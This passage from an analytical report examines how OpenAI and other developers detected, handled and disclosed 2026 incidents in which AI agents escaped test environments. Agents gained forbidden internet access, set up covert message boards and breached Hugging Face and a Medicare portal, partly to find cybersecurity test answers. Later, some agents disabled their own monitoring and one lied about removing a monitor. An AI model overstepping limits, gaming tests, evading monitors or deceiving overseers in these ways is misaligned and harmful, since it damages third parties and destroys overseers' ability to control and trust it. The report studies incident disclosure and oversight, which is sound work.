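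| Anthropic's models breach three organisations, from April 2026 | By 30 July | — | Anthropic, 30 July | External cyber tests halted on 23 July |
| OpenAI agent enters Australian Medicare portal, 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | Australia's prime minister, 24 September | Promise of earlier notice, 6 October |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 9–13 July 2026 | Alert on 19 July, link made on 20 July | By 21 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | Test runs stopped from 19 July |
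| OpenAI agents weaken internal monitoring, 3 and 6 October 2026 | 6 October for the second case | Internal incident | OpenAI, 20 October | New tests for evasion of monitoring |

Meta also disclosed an incident in August 2026. In September Google confirmed events that dated from May, but only after a press report.

The GPT-4o case is the only one in the table that ordinary users noticed first. The update made ChatGPT praise people and agree with them too readily, and users posted examples within days. In a review published the following week, OpenAI admitted that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. The company had launched it anyway because its other test results and trial users' reactions looked good. The public could alert OpenAI because anyone could open the product and see the problem, whereas nobody outside the company could have watched its agents in the summer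 of 2026.

### The signs OpenAI missed

Most of OpenAI's agents were not permitted to use the internet or communicate with one another during training and testing, but in May 2026 some found ways around both restrictions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages on a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled the next warning did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

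That warning came on 4 July, when heavy activity by the agents knocked out a shared internal system. Security staff removed exposed credentials, blocked a known weakness, rebuilt the system and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents had restored their message board and internet access. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, mainly to look for answers to a cybersecurity test.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Before July the company already monitored most of its internal coding agents this way, but not these tests. The estimate may overstate how well the monitoring works, because OpenAI had used the findings of its investigation to make its monitors better at catching this type of behaviour, so they should be expected to catch this incident.

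The investigation that identified the agents began with OpenAI's own security alert on 19 July. Staff connected their agents to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, presumably helped by what Hugging Face had published. Without that announcement, they might have taken longer to identify the victim.

The AI blogger thezvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, gave OpenAI "nonzero credit" for disclosing the hack quickly once it knew, but pointed out that Hugging Face had already reported it to the authorities. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there had been no malicious intent. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reported that some people thought the announcement was a publicity stunt. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later admission that it had missed signs since May, which embarrassed the company and gave its opponents evidence.

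The first accounts needed correcting. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reported an outside review's finding that roughly 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face, not one or two. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach lists other changes that the companies made to their accounts, and argues that a correction is a failure of public reporting only if it is made silently rather than dated. By that standard, OpenAI did better than the Los Angeles Fire Department with its Palisades report.

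### Ninety-seven days in Australia

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

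OpenAI found the episode during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, and had logged it by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email in a routine check almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026).

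The public learned of the breach after 97 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find and log it and another 29 to tell the agency. The Australian government then knew about it for 14 days before the public did. The messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI might go public before they were ready.

The 29-day delay in notification is the hardest part of OpenAI's response to defend. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He called its response "not good enough" and said it had learned it was better to notify people even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

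By contrast, OpenAI notified Hugging Face within about a day of making the connection. Hugging Face had already disclosed its intrusion publicly, whereas Services Australia suspected nothing. A company concerned about its reputation would be expected to give notice faster when others might find out anyway. But the attack on Hugging Face was also far more serious, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach while sorting through a huge number of old records. Two cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

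The order of publication is still awkward for OpenAI. On 26 August, two weeks after it logged the Medicare breach, it published a long, self-critical post about the separate Hugging Face incident. The post did not mention Medicare, and a reader could easily have concluded that the company had told the public about everything serious it knew.

OpenAI could also fairly say that it found the Medicare breach only because it went looking. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and it said it was spending over $500,000 a day on the review. Few of the fire or ambulance services in earlier sections searched their old records for harm that nobody had complained about. The attention after July probably helped prompt OpenAI's search, though the company would have had reason to look for more breaches without it.

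### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI promised an outside assessment within days of its first announcement. The assessment, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on 26 August alongside the company's own 37-page technical report. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises.

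Their findings made the incident look worse than the public had thought, but their investigation was narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, while Wijk and colleagues give the dates as 26 June to 13 July on Redwood's website. Even the longer period starts a month after an OpenAI team first noticed the agents' behaviour and ends before Hugging Face's announcement. The scope also left out OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

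Outside reviewers checked what the agents did, but not how OpenAI responded. They did not examine why nobody acted on the signs in May, or when staff first suspected that the agents attacking Hugging Face were theirs. On both questions, the public mostly has to trust OpenAI's account.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected more broadly that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite the investigators back. This is a real weakness. The National Transportation Safety Board, by contrast, doesn't need an airline's goodwill to investigate its next crash. But the report states that, except where it says otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, and a company suppressing bad news would hardly have let through a count of 700 attackers. OpenAI more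 likely influenced the report by deciding what the investigators would look at.

In late July, after the Hugging Face incident, METR urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

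In November OpenAI agreed to let METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire work inside the company. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes Apollo's terms. A team of six will spend four months there and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request removals because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way.

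That last condition would matter a great deal in an investigation of missed warnings, because people often don't write down why they ignored a warning. For now the four groups are mainly assessing models, training and safeguards. Thezvi welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of the September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

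IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that OpenAI admitted political pressure had forced it to act. The sentence it quotes is milder, with OpenAI writing that the assessments also supported its commitments under a voluntary White House accord. The company signed the agreements on 16 November, the day California sued it, but such detailed terms must have taken more than a day to negotiate.

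### Pauses and a cancelled release

The next table compares the main actions with the publicity around them.

| Action | Date | Publicity at the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws the GPT-4o update | From 28 April 2025 | After complaints from users |
| OpenAI rebuilds its internal system and resumes tests | 5–8 July 2026 | None |
| OpenAI stops the test runs | From 19 July | Three days after Hugging Face's announcement, before anyone had publicly linked OpenAI to it |
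| Anthropic halts external cyber tests | 23 July | Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, a week before its own |
| OpenAI announces a two-week training pause | 18 August | Four weeks after its disclosure |
| OpenAI announces a wider pause | By 25 September | As it disclosed incidents involving US government websites |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported on 28 September | During widespread coverage of earlier incidents |

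The August pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that the company did not plan to release. OpenAI also locked away that model's weights and held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. These steps got less attention than the pause, but locking away the weights dealt more directly with the model mainly responsible for the attack.

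Three weeks after the restart, another agent escaped its test environment during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, according to California's complaint as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

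By 25 September OpenAI had said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Around the same time, ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reported that the company's models had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. Press accounts disagreed about whether these interactions or the escape of 20 September had prompted the pause.

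Outsiders also had trouble telling how far the pause extended. On 3 October an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol, one of OpenAI's newest models, was repairing a testing system inside the company, so the pause had either ended by then or did not apply to that model.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was different because the public learned of it from the Wall Street Journal rather than from OpenAI. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorised task. A company seeking credit for restraint would normally announce such a decision, so this one looks more like a response to the test results. OpenAI may also have considered its reputation, since another escape that week would have been disastrous for it. The company later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the cancellation delayed the product line but did not end it.

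### Publicity or the incident itself

OpenAI's response to the outage on 4 July is the closest comparison without publicity. The outage involved the same kind of agents on the same system as the later attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing within days. From 19 July, when the attack was already public, it stopped test runs, paused training, invited investigators and published two long accounts. One could conclude that publicity explains the different responses.

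But OpenAI also knew much more by then. On 5 July the leaders handling the problem thought they had a security fault in one internal system. By 20 July they knew that their agents had broken into another company. They would probably have stopped the tests at that point even if no reporter had heard of the break-in. They began stopping them on 19 July, before they had connected the break-in to their agents.

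Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* relays a Reuters report in which five people familiar with the matter said staff had raised security concerns for years, including with executives and the board. In August 2026, according to one source, OpenAI moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems to security work. The company says it had already protected its most sensitive projects separately. If the sources are right, a few weeks of crisis led to more change than years of internal warnings, but the attack and the publicity came too close together to tell which mattered more.

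Anthropic's case separates them somewhat better. It halted its external cyber tests a week before it told the public about its own three breaches, so criticism of those breaches cannot explain the halt. Anthropic may have been responding to OpenAI's announcement two days earlier. That announcement gave other developers good reason to check whether their own models had done the same thing, much as workplaces near an employer named in an OSHA press release apparently fixed their own hazards. Anthropic may also have expected that it would have to disclose what it found, and wanted to be able to say that the tests had stopped.

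Each cause probably explains different parts of OpenAI's response. Discovering the attack is enough to explain why the company stopped the runs and locked away the model. It explains less well why OpenAI published its agents' messages, gave outsiders access, and promised to notify victims sooner. Those steps were directed at an outside audience, and the promise of earlier notice came at a parliamentary hearing. On 16 September OpenAI also disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). That process could outlast the public attention, though it is too early to know.

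### Repairs that outsiders cannot see

OpenAI says it used the pauses to strengthen its research systems, and that the work caused significant delays. A suspicious reader might think the pauses were a substitute for repairs, because a pause is easy to understand and few people can judge whether a company has isolated its test networks properly.

The escape of 20 September allows a rough comparison. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first internet access that OpenAI has dated, on 26 May, and the alert of 19 July. In September, detection took minutes. That is a large improvement if the two episodes are comparable, and the evidence for it comes from a complaint written by people who had no wish to flatter OpenAI.

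Stopping the agent went less well. In August, OpenAI had said that for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Two hours is four times that limit. The delay suggests that OpenAI had improved its alarms faster than its procedure for acting on them, though the company may not have put this alert in the most severe class, and no court has tested the allegation.

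In October two OpenAI agents interfered with their own monitoring. One had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat system and treated this as permission to turn off alerts to the security team. The other removed a monitor from a program it was copying and then denied it, according to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The company said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

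These cases show that the repairs were incomplete, but not that they were fake. They also raise a longer-term problem, because OpenAI's plan depends heavily on reading what its models write as they reason. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that the new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this monitoring in some tests.

### What candour cost

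OpenAI disclosed the October cases within about two weeks, although no victim or reporter had found them. Four weeks later, on 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited the cases in a lawsuit against OpenAI (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, as MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, and California served one in October.

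Some of the official criticism was careless. Alabama's Attorney General called the incident a "massive" data breach in the full title of *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), but Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets. Pennsylvania's Attorney General said in a statement that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, but the model mainly responsible had only been used internally. Developers who read such statements may conclude that publishing details of an incident does not protect them from exaggeration.

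California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI misled the public about its safety and created a public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents, leaving about two-thirds undisclosed. The larger figure counts losses of control, not successful attacks.

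*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to detail every incident and answering subpoenas largely with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and engaged constructively with the attorney general. He said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified.

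California is seeking $2,500 from each of two named defendants for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000, less than OpenAI says it spends on its review in a day. A court could count violations differently. The state also wants the company to give up profits and change how it works, which could cost far more.

Pusateri's complaint about being singled out has some basis. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. Suppose two developers each had 80 incidents, and one published 27 while the other published two. The first would look more than ten times as dangerous, and a prosecutor would have much more material against it. Until a reporter found out, Google's delay looked sensible from this point of view.

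OpenAI's experience is a poor test of whether companies are punished for being candid about incidents. Its attack on Hugging Face was the most serious incident of its kind that the company had found, Hugging Face announced it first, and part of California's case is that OpenAI was not candid enough. Anthropic would be a better test, because it disclosed its three breaches itself. An Australian Senate inquiry asked Anthropic's chief executive to appear alongside Altman, and the company told a separate parliamentary hearing that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites. That is some extra scrutiny, but lawmakers might have called the head of such a prominent developer even if it had disclosed nothing.

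OpenAI's openness probably increased its legal exposure, but it is much less certain that silence would have served it better. The clearest way to find out would be to give the same outside investigators equal access to several developers, count the serious incidents at each, and compare the counts with what each company had published and how much criticism it had received.

Reporting rules that applied to every developer would reduce the advantage of staying quiet. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. On 16 October, three US federal bodies issued ten voluntary practices for managing such incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. The practices define an incident as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the limits or oversight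 its operator has set. That definition would cover both the Hugging Face attack and the disabled monitors, and it does not require the deaths or billion-dollar losses that California's reporting law mostly focuses on. A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report incidents within 72 hours, but only those that pose an acute risk to national security.
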